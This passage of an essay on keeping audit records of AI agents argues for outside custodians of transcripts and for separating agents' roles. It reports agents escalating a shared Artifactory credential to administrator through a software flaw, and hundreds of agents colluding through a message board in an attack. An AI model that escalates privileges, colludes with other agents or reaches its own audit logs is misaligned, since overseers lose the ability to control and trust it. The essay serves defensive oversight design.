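The July intrusion is a strong argument for keeping at least some agent records outside the developer's control. OpenAI chose to share the transcripts, which is how the public learned why the agents had attacked. Wijk and colleagues praise its openness and say it gave them more data when they asked. Another developer might be less willing to share transcripts, or might be in a dispute where they would harm its case. An outside copy made while the agents were running would also protect the records from agents that had taken over the developer's machines.

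The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it. They would need records of the training as well as transcripts of the incident.

Keeping transcripts also carries considerable risks, because they can contain passwords, customers' data and the salaries in the payroll example. To limit this exposure, Anthropic advises keeping them for less time or not writing them, which is the opposite of what an investigator needs. Each additional copy can also be stolen. Hugging Face analysed its logs in-house and considered it an advantage that none of the stolen credentials in them left its systems.

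Developers also regard chains of thought as trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to learn how a model works or to train its own. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the excerpts and removing some figures. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment.

METR acknowledges that a full outside investigation could take weeks or months, and a company under attack cannot wait that long to shut down a server. Its engineers need immediate access to the logs and the ability to stop agents without asking an outsider.

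Much of this conflict disappears if the outsider stores the records without reading them. A developer could encrypt each transcript as the agent produces it and send a copy to a custodian, while a third party holds the key until an agreed kind of incident occurs. The engineers would keep their own working copy. Sending only a hash of each record would cost less and also keep the contents private. But a hash cannot restore a deleted transcript, and neither method proves that the record was true when the harness wrote it. For ordinary business use, a log server run by another team is probably enough. The case for an outside custodian is much stronger for tests of a developer's most capable models, especially with safeguards turned off.

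### Where the old roles fit

Denying an agent the audit role, including permission to delete logs, is less disruptive than denying it to a human administrator. The inconvenience that led Red Hat to merge its roles hardly arises with an agent, which can have a separate account for each task, with only the rights that task needs. An agent repairing a payroll program, for example, does not need access to the audit trail. If it needs something more, it can ask a person.

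OpenAI's research environment did not closely follow this separation. By design, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so that credential alone could not identify which agent had acted. Agents then used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Denying an agent a role is no protection if the agent can find a way to take it, and ExploitGym selects for that skill. The logs therefore need to be on a system that the agent cannot reach over the network, even if it gains every right on its own machine.

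Separation of duty also assumes that people in different roles will not readily collude, since each has a career to lose. But about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Having one agent audit another is therefore a weaker safeguard than having one person audit another, particularly if both agents run the same model. A model from a different developer, or a person who checks a sample of the work, would be a better auditor.

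The developer still has the role of Gligor's System Programmer. It trains the model, usually runs it, and often writes the harness that produces the transcript. Its updates can change what a customer's audit trail contains. For instance, before version 2.1.283, Claude Code's traces left out the output of its web tools, even for companies that had asked for tool output. Gligor's solution was to lock the System Programmer out while the machine was in service, but this doesn't work for a hosted model because the developer runs the service.
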